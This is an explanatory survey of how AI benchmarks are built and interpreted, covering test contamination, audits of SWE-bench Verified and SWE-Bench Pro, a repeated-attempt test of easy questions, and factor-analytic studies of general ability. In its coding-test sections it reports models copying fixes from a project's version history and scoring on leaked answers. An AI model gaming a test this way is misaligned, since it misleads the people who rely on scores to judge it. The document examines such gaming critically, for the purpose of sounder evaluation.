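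In the third method, the researchers hid either one of the wrong options or a long word from the question and asked the model to restore it. They counted a question as memorised if the model restored the exact word or at least half of the option. By this rule the models had memorised 72.5% of the questions on average, which is almost certainly far too high. Reddy M and Karmakar compare the results with random guessing from the whole vocabulary, but language models learn to predict missing words from context. If three options are "major third", "perfect fourth" and "octave", a musician could also make a good guess at the fourth. Running the same test on newly written questions would give a fair baseline.

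DeepSeek-R1's results look more like a fault in the experiment than a finding about memory. It got only 29.2% of the original questions right, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and never restored a word exactly. Reddy M and Karmakar suggest it stored the questions in a compressed, conceptual form. But the same model did well on generated music theory questions, so a simpler explanation is that the software misread the output of a model that reasons at length before answering.

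Other researchers examine the probability a model gives each word, because memorised text tends to get unusually high probabilities. Predictable text, such as a standard definition, does too. All these methods can suggest contamination, but none reliably estimates how many points it adds to a model's score.

### New questions for an old skill

Testers do not need to prove that a model saw the test questions in training if they write a second test of the same skill. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI did this for GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems. Their version, GSM1k, has about a thousand new human-written problems designed to match the old ones in difficulty. Some families of models scored up to about eight percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time lost little. Most of the skill was therefore real, but the old test had overstated some models'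 ability more than others'.

GSM-Symbolic, which researchers at Apple published later that year, turned 100 of the old problems into templates with interchangeable names and numbers. Scores varied between versions that required the same steps, and they tended to fall when the numbers changed. The researchers also added irrelevant clauses. In the best-known example, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Several models subtracted those five from the total. Such clauses reduced some models' accuracy by up to 65%.

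Newer models are much steadier on problems of this kind. In Humanity's First Exam, a test from November 2026 discussed below, the mathematical and symbolic questions come in sets of four variants. GPT-6.2 Astra has an average 98.3% chance of getting all four variants in a set right on four attempts each. But in about 8% of all wrong answers on that test, the model still accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle and overlooked the changed detail, much as earlier models did with altered false-belief stories.

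### Three reasons for a lower score

A model may do worse on new questions because it memorised the old ones, because the new ones are harder, or because it can handle the usual wording and format but often fails when they change.

A tester can partly separate these explanations. Suppose a model scores 90% on an old music test and 78% on a new one, while people who have seen neither test score 85% and 80%. The people's five-point drop shows roughly how much harder the new test is, which leaves seven points of the model's 12-point drop to explain. The tester then rewords the new questions. If many of the model's answers change, its skill is fragile, because it cannot have memorised unpublished questions. If its answers stay the same, memorisation of the old test becomes the more likely explanation, especially if the model did best on the old questions it can recite.

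People are an imperfect guide to whether the old and new tests are equally difficult, because they and models find different things difficult. A model whose training ended before the old test came out is a better guide, if it is good enough to attempt both tests. Testers also need to check individual answers, not just averages, because rewording may turn as many wrong answers into right ones as the reverse, leaving the average unchanged even though the model is unreliable.

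### Training that resembles the test

A model can gain points on a test without having seen any of its questions. In *Benchmark Shadows*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for gains on a targeted test without a matching gain in broader ability. They suggest this happens when training data concentrates on the patterns the test rewards.

Zou and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch several times. One run used varied data throughout. In another, the first half of the data was a random tenth of the usual material, repeated ten times. In a third, a language model had rewritten the first half in simpler, more common words and converted the computer code to JavaScript. The second half was varied in every run. The researchers then examined the statistics of the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts. By the end, the model trained on repeated data had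 largely recovered, but the effects of the simplified data were still present in the deeper layers.

This is weak evidence about test scores, because Zou and colleagues report none for these runs. The lasting difference is also small on their main summary measure, the share of weight matrices in a range they associate with good training. That share was 77.2% after the simplified data and 78.6% after the varied data. Changing the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, lowered it to 61.2%.

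Zou and colleagues' evidence about scores comes from comparing three existing models that process both images and text. AndesVL scored 96.0% on questions about scanned documents, slightly above Qwen3-VL's 95.3%, but only 27.1% on a test of visual mathematics where Qwen3-VL scored 51.6%. One would expect this pattern if AndesVL's training had concentrated on documents. But the models differ in many other ways, and Zou and colleagues say the comparison cannot establish a cause. The music theory experiment with Qwen3-8B is more direct evidence, because that model improved much more on questions like its training exercises than on a teacher's own test.

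### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

The best-documented decline of a major test, SWE-bench Verified, involved both contamination and bad marking. The test has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the model receives a report of a problem and the code from before the fix. It passes if its repaired code satisfies a set of software tests that it can't see. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after experienced engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks from an earlier version and removed those with serious faults.

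The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests required details that the problem report never mentioned. One required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair with a different function name failed. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

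The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3, but the faulty ones still number about 82, or 16% of the test's 500 tasks. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%, so a score of 80.9% left little room to measure improvement. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5–10% of tasks were faulty, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the test "Flawed".

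OpenAI also noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the problem report did not explicitly request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that the Django project had added this setting around version 4.1. A model that made a sensible repair without remembering Django's history would have failed. The faulty tests therefore gave models that had seen the answers a larger advantage than a well-made test would have.

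To look for exposure more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models for up to 15 turns about each task. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, reproduced details of the problem report and the exact correction. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have revealed them in its questions, so another model checked the strongest cases for hints. This is convincing evidence that all three models had been exposed to some of the tasks. It is weaker support for OpenAI's statement that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure, because the company did not estimate what the models would have scored without it.

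In Epoch AI's review of the test, Brand and Denain rate its contamination risk as high and note that it consists of simple bug fixes in familiar projects. Even an uncontaminated version would therefore have supported only a limited claim.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that test too, and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A review led by AI agents found 200 broken tasks (about 27%), and a separate review by engineers found 249 (about 34%). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, one task description called for a single space where the hidden test expected two.

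If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 70%, so the score of 80.3% must include some broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete work. On others, a model may guess or remember the unstated requirement, or find the answer while working on the task. Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June because some models had copied the solution from the project's version history. Epoch AI prevents this on SWE-bench Verified by deleting the later history and blocking internet access, but these steps don't remove what a model learned in training.

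### Easy questions, sixteen times over

A test can also use new, easy questions to check whether a model gets them right every time. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) began with mistakes by AI models that people had shared on social media. They identified 23 basic skills and wrote new questions for each. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

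A question qualified only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. Kelly and colleagues then wrote four variants of each question, changing details such as names, layout or clause order while trying to keep the difficulty the same. Each variant also had to make at least one model in a panel of seven fail. This produced 315 families of five questions.

Four people then attempted each original question without calculators, web searches or AI. The researchers removed 64 families because fewer than three of the four people had solved the original. They removed another 115 after finding ambiguous wording, wrong answers or variants that changed the task, and then dropped one variant from each remaining family. The final test has 544 questions in 136 families of four. The questions cover 20 skills, and 58% include an image.

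Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The main score extends pass^k, the chance that k attempts at a task all succeed, to a whole family. It is the chance that four attempts at each of the four questions, 16 answers in all, are all correct:

family pass^4 = Π C(cⱼ, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here cⱼ is the number of correct answers out of six on question j, and Π multiplies the results for the four questions together. If a model gets 23 of its 24 answers in a family right, three questions contribute 1 and the fourth contributes 5/15. The family's score is then 33%, although the model's ordinary accuracy is 96%.

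| Model | Single attempt | All 16 answers right | Same, mathematical and symbolic | Same, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |
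| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts but averaged only 86% on a stricter measure that requires all 16 answers to be right. Small differences between models also grow on the stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure. Part of that gap comes from refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer 1.6% of the time, which lowered its stricter score by 4.4 points.

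Failure on one question only weakly predicted failure on its variants. Gemini 4 Carbon had a 93.8% chance of getting four out of four on a typical question. If its failures had been unrelated, it would have scored 0.938⁴, or 77.4%, on whole families, and it scored 80.5%. A complete lack of the skill doesn't fit this pattern well, since a model without it should fail throughout a family. Memorisation of old questions is also a poor explanation for the failures, because the questions were new.

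This looks like fragile skill, but many of the failures were consistent. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times. Almost all of GPT-6.2 Astra's failures were of this kind, on roughly a dozen questions. Models also tended to fail the same questions. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same variant. The 18 models together answered it wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, compared with 11 wrong answers on the other three questions combined. Some detail must have made that variant harder for models, even though the researchers had checked that its logic was the same.

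A language model attributed about 73% of the wrong answers to errors of visual perception, most often misjudging a position, direction or path, or miscounting. A second model's classification gave almost the same share. More reasoning did little to reduce these errors. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its stricter score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision questions.

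The description "easy for people" needs some qualification, because individual people got 90.8% of the retained original questions right, below the best models' single-attempt scores. They were not asked to answer the variants or repeat their answers. A person with an independent 90.8% chance on each of four questions would get all four right only 68% of the time. The test therefore suggests that people and the best models fail at different things, but it does not show that people are more reliable overall. In the larger set of original questions, people did best on vision and worst on mathematical and symbolic tasks, whereas the models showed the reverse order on the final set.

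### What selection by failure does to a score

Choosing questions that models get wrong biases a test, just as publishing only a model's successes biases a demonstration. Suppose a model always fails 20 of 1,000 easy questions and slips on 2% of its attempts at the rest, so its overall accuracy is 96%. A tester tries each question once and keeps the 40 or so that the model got wrong. About half of those were random slips, which the model will usually get right next time, so it scores about 49% on the selected questions in a second run. That is far below its overall accuracy, yet it looks like a large improvement on the 0% it scored on those questions in the first run, although the model hasn't changed.

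Humanity's First Exam has a weaker form of this bias, because 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions. But new models often share the weaknesses of old ones, so the scores probably understate how reliably these models answer everyday easy questions. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their questions are not a uniform sample of such queries. The human scores have the opposite bias, since the researchers kept only questions that most of the people had solved.

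Selection can also affect the ranking. Of the seven models that screened the variants, three were from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If weaknesses persist from one generation of a company's models to the next, the test contains more questions that exploit Google's and Anthropic's weaknesses than OpenAI's. OpenAI's models took three of the top four places and may well deserve them, but screening with equal numbers of models from each company would have made the comparison fairer.

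Despite this bias, selecting questions that models fail is an efficient way to find out what goes wrong. A random sample of easy questions would mostly be ones that every leading model gets right, so a tester might need many thousands to collect as many visual errors. To estimate how often users will encounter those errors, the tester would still need a random sample of what users ask.

### Private, dated and generated questions

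Keeping questions private is the simplest protection. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their questions and withheld the other 432. But outsiders can't check the withheld questions for mistakes, and the SWE-bench audits show how many can survive an expert review. Anyone who tests a model on a company's servers also has to send that company the questions and trust it to keep them private. Test makers who publish their questions can password-protect the files or add a string that marks them for exclusion from training. These measures take little effort, but they don't stop people from discussing the questions elsewhere.

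Another approach is to use questions newer than the model. LiveCodeBench, a programming test from 2024, records when each contest problem appeared, so testers can compare a model's results on problems from before and after its training ended. Testers have to keep adding problems, since today's new ones may be in the next model's training data. A model will also do worse on the newer problems if later contests are harder, even if it hasn't memorised the older ones.

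A program can easily generate an almost unlimited number of variants for a test, but it can also generate them for training. A model may then learn the template without learning much of the wider skill. Variants that people write need careful checking. In Humanity's First Exam, the quality check eliminated 46% of the 251 families that had passed the human test.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard come with an audit trail. It would include audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on a cleaner subset of the tasks, so that readers could see whether a model's lead depends on the doubtful ones.

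Test makers can keep their current questions private and still let outsiders check old ones for errors by publishing each batch when a new one replaces it. They need to write every batch by the same rules and run some of the same models on both the old and new batches. Otherwise, a lower score on the new batch could just mean its questions are harder.

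## What correlations between tests say about general ability

A model that keeps its score on new and reworded music questions is probably good at music questions, but this does not show whether it is likely to be good at law or programming. To find out, researchers collect many models' scores on many tests and check whether the models that do well on one tend to do well on the others.

| Model | Music | Law | Programming |
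|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 79 | 70 |
| B | 74 | 77 | 61 |
| C | 60 | 52 | 58 |
| D | 41 | 45 | 30 |

In these invented scores, the models rank in the same order on every test, so you could guess their order on the other two tests from the music scores alone. Psychologists call it a *positive manifold* when every test correlates positively with every other. Charles Spearman found this pattern in schoolchildren's results in 1904 and proposed a single general factor, g, to explain it.

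Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports a strong positive manifold, meaning that scores on different tests correlate positively, for 39 language models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks. Krakauer also points out that "general intelligence" in psychology describes correlations between abilities, not simply how many abilities someone has. A group of models could all be poor at everything and still show a strong general factor, as long as the models that were least poor at music were also least poor at law.

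### Factor analysis with three tests

Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities that would produce the correlations in the table. With a single factor, the model is

z = λg + u

where z is a model's score on one test, measured in standard deviations from the average, and g is the model's position on the hidden factor. The loading λ expresses how strongly the test depends on that factor, and u covers everything peculiar to the test, such as its format, the special skills it needs and luck. If the u terms of different tests are unrelated, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings.

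Suppose that, in a much longer table, music correlates with law at 0.72 and with programming at 0.63, and law correlates with programming at 0.56. Loadings of 0.9 for music, 0.8 for law and 0.7 for programming reproduce all three correlations. The square of a test's loading is the share of its variance that the factor accounts for. Here the shares are 81%, 64% and 49%, an average of 65%.

A single factor will fit almost any three positive correlations, so checking the idea requires a fourth test. If a second music test has a loading of 0.8, it should correlate with the first at 0.72. If the actual correlation is 0.90, the two music tests share something that the law and programming tests lack, and the analyst adds a second factor. To avoid adding factors that only capture noise, analysts compare the real table with tables of random numbers of the same size. They keep a factor only if its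 *eigenvalue*, the amount of variance it captures when each test contributes one unit, is larger than chance would produce.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reviews the first attempts to do this with language models. In 2023 Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 34 tasks and found three factors, which they called comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. Ilić and Gignac (2024) studied 591 models and found that one factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. The categories of the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities did not fit the models, although the researchers had expected them to.

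### Item response theory

Factor analysis usually starts from whole-test scores. Item response theory starts from the answers to individual questions, and in its most common form it says that

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The *discrimination* a is how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. The expression exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x.

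If a music question has b = 0 and a = 1.5, a model with θ = 1 has a 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)) = 1/1.22, or 82%, chance of answering correctly. A model with θ = 0 has a 50% chance, and one with θ = −1 has an 18% chance, so the question separates the strong model (θ = 1) from the weak one (θ = −1) well. With a = 0.5, the strong and weak models' chances would be 62% and 38%, and a single answer would be weak evidence of which model gave it. For multiple-choice questions, many analysts add a floor for guessing. With four options, the floor is 25%, which raises the strong model's chance on the original question from 82% to 86%.

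Software estimates ability and difficulty, which nobody observes directly, by searching for the values that make the recorded answers most probable. It therefore assigns high difficulty to questions that strong models miss, and high ability to models that answer difficult questions correctly. The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit.

If every model answers the same questions, item response theory may add little to an ordinary average. Stanford CRFM's *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (2025) uses the simplest version, the Rasch model, in which all questions separate stronger from weaker models equally well. On one dataset, its ability estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with average scores and ranked the models identically.

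The method is more useful for choosing questions and for comparing models that answered different ones. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses it to select questions suited to each model, because a question far too hard for a weak model may be informative about a strong one. In the formula above, the information a question provides about ability is a²P(1 − P), which is highest when the model has an even chance of answering correctly. A question the model gets right 98% of the time provides about 8% of that maximum.

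The formula can also flag odd results. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, points out that a model failing easy questions but passing much harder ones does not fit the curve, even if its total score is ordinary.

### A single scale built from 39 tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same curve to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* page, the fitting procedure estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, with another parameter for how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models link their benchmarks. For example, if one was tested on an old benchmark and the other on a new one, a third model's scores on both indicate how much harder the new one is.

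Because the scale has no natural unit, Epoch AI fixes it by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. On this scale, Epoch AI calculates that the best models gained 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. However, a gain from 130 to 140 is not necessarily the same improvement as a gain from 140 to 150, because the spacing depends on the curve Epoch AI chose. Epoch AI also publishes charts that convert an index value into an expected score on each benchmark, which is easier to interpret.

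Epoch AI also found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The first figure is good convergent evidence that tests in a category measure something in common. The discriminant evidence that each category measures a distinct ability is weak, because benchmarks in different categories correlate almost as strongly.

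Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the largest pattern in scores after general capability is a contrast between models that are good at agentic tasks and models that are good at vision and mathematics. The pattern is called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models were at the agentic end.

### One factor for creativity

Psychologists have long debated whether creativity is a single ability, since a good poet may be an unimaginative engineer. In *AGC-Bench*, Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) asked the same question about language models on a much larger scale than earlier studies. They screened 3,101 papers, found 497 creativity benchmarks and prepared 78 datasets to run in the same software. The analysis uses the 67 that are essentially text-only, which cover brainstorming, problem solving, science and engineering, stories, figurative language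 and humour.

Each of 83 models answered up to 50 items from every dataset, mostly with reasoning switched off. Beaty and colleagues kept each dataset's original scoring method. For 24 datasets, that meant having another language model judge the answers, so they used three judges from different companies and corrected for how lenient each one was. The correction is a form of item response theory in which judges differ in severity, much as questions differ in difficulty.

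Beaty and colleagues then put all the datasets on a common scale, averaged them within each domain, and ran a factor analysis on the six domain averages for 83 models. The first eigenvalue was 4.89 out of a possible 6, so one factor explained 81.5% of the variance. No other eigenvalue was above 0.47, and all six loadings were between 0.87 and 0.94.

The factor still explained 73.6% of the variance when the researchers used only datasets scored by a formula, so shared taste among the judges does not fully account for it. Leaving out stories, the largest domain, hardly changed the result.

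However, the 81.5% is for domain averages, and averaging can turn weak correlations between datasets into strong correlations between domains. Suppose each domain had 11 datasets, and any two datasets, from the same domain or different ones, had a correlation of only 0.24. Averaging would cancel most of what is peculiar to each dataset, so the domain averages would correlate at about 0.78. The first factor would then explain about 81% of the variance in the domain averages, but only about 25% of the variance in the separate datasets. Averaging also removes some random noise from using 50 items, so domain averages are a fair basis for claims about domains, but they don't predict well how a model will do on one creative task.

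In a smaller experiment, Beaty and colleagues gave people and models five creative tasks, including finding unusual uses for a brick and writing a short story, and analysed results from 201 people and 80 models. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently test-takers perform across tasks, was 0.64 for the models and 0.42 for the people. These values correspond to average correlations between tasks of about 0.26 and 0.13. Creativity was therefore more general in models than in people, but a model's score on one task was still a weak guide to its score on another.

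The five tasks and the 67 datasets also ranked the models quite differently, with a correlation of 0.56. One small Mistral model ranked 69th of 80 on the datasets but third on the tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked 14th on the datasets and last on the tasks. The tasks measured novelty and diversity, whereas the datasets used many kinds of scoring. Both sets of results are called "creativity", but they are not interchangeable.

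### Is the creativity factor separate from general ability?

Beaty and colleagues compared each model's overall creativity score with measures of reasoning, knowledge and size.

| Measure | Models | Correlation with creativity |
|---|---|---|
| Letter-string analogies (reasoning) | 82 | 0.55 |
| MMLU-Pro (mainly knowledge) | 57 | 0.62 |
| Total parameters, open-weight models only | 42 | 0.69 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 74 | 0.77 |
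| MMMU-Pro (questions with images) | 35 | 0.85 |

In a letter-string analogy, the solver works out how one string of letters changed and applies the same change to another string. The researchers shuffled the alphabet so that familiar patterns would not help. After they controlled for each model's score on these analogies, one factor still explained 76.8% of the remaining variance, and they concluded that creativity is not the same as reasoning.

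That conclusion may be right, but this check is weaker than it looks, because removing any measure that correlates only 0.55 with the creativity score will leave most of the factor in place, whatever the factor consists of. A stricter check would remove several broad measures at once, such as the Intelligence Index and MMLU-Pro.

A comparison with human judgement gives better evidence that creativity can be measured separately from reasoning and knowledge. Models with higher creativity scores agreed more with people's ratings of 1,862 creative responses, with a correlation of 0.66. The partial correlation was 0.34 after controlling for reasoning and knowledge, so the creativity score contained some information that the other tests lacked.

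Beaty and colleagues also tried to change the scores of individual models. On the five tasks, telling 18 models to "be creative" instead of "be effective" had about four times the effect of switching on reasoning in another ten models. One would expect this from a measure of creativity, but the instruction also reveals fairly directly what earns a high score.

### Why scores rise together

A general factor describes differences among the models in the table. If we tested children aged five to fifteen, those with bigger feet would have larger vocabularies because they are older, but the correlation would nearly vanish if we tested only ten-year-olds. Similarly, Epoch AI warns that tests covering a wide range of release dates will have higher correlations, because language models released years apart differ on almost any task. This is also why the correlation of 0.98 between Kosinski's two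 kinds of false-belief task was unconvincing.

The effect can be large. Two tests that each have a loading of 0.9 correlate at 0.81. If we keep only models whose general levels are spread half as widely, the correlation falls to 0.52. Someone choosing between two leading models therefore can't rely on a correlation calculated from five years of releases.

High scores across different tests are partly related to model size. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues analysed more than 4,000 models in *AI Cartography* (2026), using six tests from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face. In their preferred analysis, each answer depends on a general factor and a factor specific to the test. Models with more parameters scored steadily higher on the general factor, while most of the test-specific factors barely changed with size. Larger models usually also get more training, so this result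 does not isolate the effect of size.

Many entries on that leaderboard are near-copies, such as slightly retrained, merged or compressed versions of the same few models. Hardy and colleagues call this *pseudo-replication*. It makes estimates look more precise than they are and lets the most popular model families determine the result. Ilić and Gignac removed redundant models for this reason, cutting the number from 3,862 to 591. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a stricter selection of 114 models, no two of which had patterns of right and wrong answers that correlated at 0.8 or more.

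Special training can raise scores on one test without raising them on others. In the analysis by Hardy and colleagues, training a model to follow instructions was associated with a large gain specific to IFEval, a test of following exact instructions. The general factor fell slightly, and the factor specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, fell much more, although that estimate was less consistent. Someone who estimated such a model's reasoning from its IFEval score would probably overestimate it.

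A strong factor can also appear when models have no single mechanism that makes them capable. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that many independent skills can produce the same correlations as a single general ability. If there are a thousand unrelated skills and each test draws on a random half of them, any two tests share about half of their skills and correlate at about 0.5. Factor analysis then finds a general factor although no general ability exists. The correlations alone are not enough to distinguish this case from one with a single general ability.

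Correlations between tests cannot establish competence in a domain that nobody tested. A model could score highest on every text test and be unable to process sound. Even when results in a new domain follow the general pattern, the general factor derived from these correlations predicts only how a model compares with the others, and the best of 80 models may still be too unreliable to use.

### Separating size from ability

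Kearns tried to separate size from ability by including size in the statistical model. The data covered 4,395 language models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult BIG-bench tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 when Kearns removed the part of each score that a model's size predicted. The lower figure is more relevant for comparing models of similar size.

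In an ordinary factor analysis of these scores, one dominant factor explained 72% of the shared variance. Kearns's "structured capabilities model" let model size influence each factor and replaced the straight-line relation between ability and score with an S-shaped curve like the one in item response theory. Three factors then explained most of the shared variance, with 41%, 36% and 14%. The first was strongest on simple counting and parsing, the second on tasks such as detecting sarcasm, and the third on keeping track of several steps. Kearns concluded that the dominant factor was illusory and had stood in for size.

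The S-shaped curve, rather than the allowance for size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. In the thesis's own comparisons, a version with the curve but no size term divided the variance almost identically, into 41%, 37% and 14%. The three new factors also remained moderately related to size.

A general factor could be real even if it were related to model size, just as children's vocabulary is real even though age predicts it. Hardy and colleagues, who used the same leaderboard, treat the general factor as real and size as one of the things that raise it. That is the more natural reading, although neither analysis can establish cause and effect.

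Kearns also tested prediction by leaving out one task at a time, fitting to the lowest 80% of scores on that task and predicting the highest 20%. The average squared error, on a transformed scale, was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for an earlier method based on principal components and 3.561 for parameter count alone. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task about the order of events. Both methods clearly predicted better than parameter count did, so test scores contain useful information that parameter count does not.

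### Several abilities inside one test

Other researchers have looked for separate abilities among the questions of a single benchmark. *BenchMIRT*, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in September 2026, is a version of item response theory in which each model has more than one ability. The institute fitted it to 100 models' answers to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without specifying what each benchmark measured. The fit produced two main dimensions, which the researchers identified as safety and general reasoning.

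Researchers usually group BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, with safety tests, but it aligned much more with reasoning. In one question, a grandfather and grandson try to book an Uber, and a model can answer wrongly because it confuses who did what. WildJailbreak's harmful requests aligned with safety, but its harmless requests, which test whether a model refuses too often, aligned with reasoning.

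WMDP, which tests dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, is an exception to the rule that all scores rise together. Ai2 gives models higher scores for refusing or not knowing the answer, so models with stronger reasoning tended to score lower. Averaging WMDP with the reasoning tests would combine scores that partly cancel out.

In HarmBench, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests, the questions about copyrighted song lyrics had much less to do with safety than the others. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) also reports that a single factor does not fit HarmBench, but it does not identify what the other factors represent. Ai2's labels are the researchers' interpretations, since the software finds only patterns of answers.

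*BenchMIRT* (Wiggers, Hugging Face blog) reports 79% accuracy in predicting answers that the software had not seen, compared with 70% for a simple baseline. The method removed about a third of the baseline's errors, but about one prediction in five was still wrong, so it is better suited to auditing a benchmark than to forecasting individual answers.

### Predicting answers from what a question needs

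Predicting whether a model will answer a new question correctly requires information about the question. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes each question by which of 35 mathematical abilities it requires, such as algebra and multi-step problem solving. A language model assigned these labels, and experts checked a tenth of them. The researchers then estimated the abilities of 41 models from one mathematics test and predicted which questions each model would get right on another.

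The measure of success was AUC, the chance that a question the model got right received a higher prediction than one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.50. AUC ranged from 0.80 to 0.89 for unseen questions from the same test and from 0.77 to 0.86 for questions from a different test.

The simpler methods in the comparison inevitably scored 0.50 because they gave a model the same chance of success on every unseen question, so they could not rank the questions. A fairer baseline would estimate each question's difficulty, perhaps from the number of steps it needs, and assume that every model has only one general ability. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the 35 abilities matter or whether the labels mainly identify hard questions.

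Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the ability estimates agreed between tests. For 14 of the 19 abilities with enough questions, correlations were above 0.5 for every pair of tests. But some models are stronger than others overall, which would produce some agreement even if the abilities were indistinguishable. By Campbell and Fiske's reasoning, if the abilities are distinct, algebra estimates from one test should correlate more with algebra estimates from another test than with geometry estimates from that other test.

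Lexin Zhou and colleagues (2025) take a similar but broader approach with ADeLe, which *Lost in Benchmarks* (2025) describes as building interpretable profiles of AI systems. A language model rates each question's demands on 18 scales that start at 0, including scales for several kinds of reasoning and knowledge. The question about the interval between C and G would rate low on reasoning and somewhat higher on specialist knowledge. A tested model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

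Adding new models to the table changes the factors but not the demand ratings, which depend only on the question. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that factor studies of language models have given conflicting results partly because their tests were not diverse enough. Psychologists took decades to assemble tests that cover most of human intelligence, and AI systems may need different ones.

Microsoft, whose researchers took part in the project, reports that the ratings predicted whether models such as GPT-4o would succeed or fail on new questions with about 88% accuracy. This figure is hard to compare with Ai2's 79%, because predictions are easier to get right when a model answers nearly every question correctly. The ratings also depend on the 18 scales covering whatever makes a question hard for a model. This is uncertain, because NIST found that question writers' judgements of difficulty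 often don't match how hard the questions are for models.

### Predicting a stronger model

Whole-test scores are easier to predict than individual answers because many of the errors cancel out. BenchPress, a method from Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), fills in missing scores by assuming that the table of scores has only two underlying dimensions. It recovered deliberately hidden scores to within 4.6 percentage points. With results from five benchmarks, it recovered the rest of a model's published scores to within 3.93 points. That is accurate enough to decide which tests to run first, but the scores of leading models often differ by less.

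Prediction would be most useful for a new model that is stronger than any in the table, but this is also the hardest case. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (2025) compares 11 ways of estimating a full benchmark score from a small selection of questions, using 19 benchmarks. All of them depended on the new model being similar to earlier ones. When the new model was stronger, few did better than averaging its results on a random sample of questions.

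A random sample works better here because it doesn't depend on the new model resembling earlier ones. The correlations in a table summarise how past models developed, and a company can train the next model differently.

### Rankings instead of scores

Like Freiesleben and Zezulka, Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues that rankings carry over to new data better than scores do. The best evidence for this in his *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* comes from ImageNet. In 2019 researchers followed the original procedure to build a new set of test photographs, and the models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The order of the models hardly changed, so anyone choosing between two models by their old scores would usually have chosen the better one.

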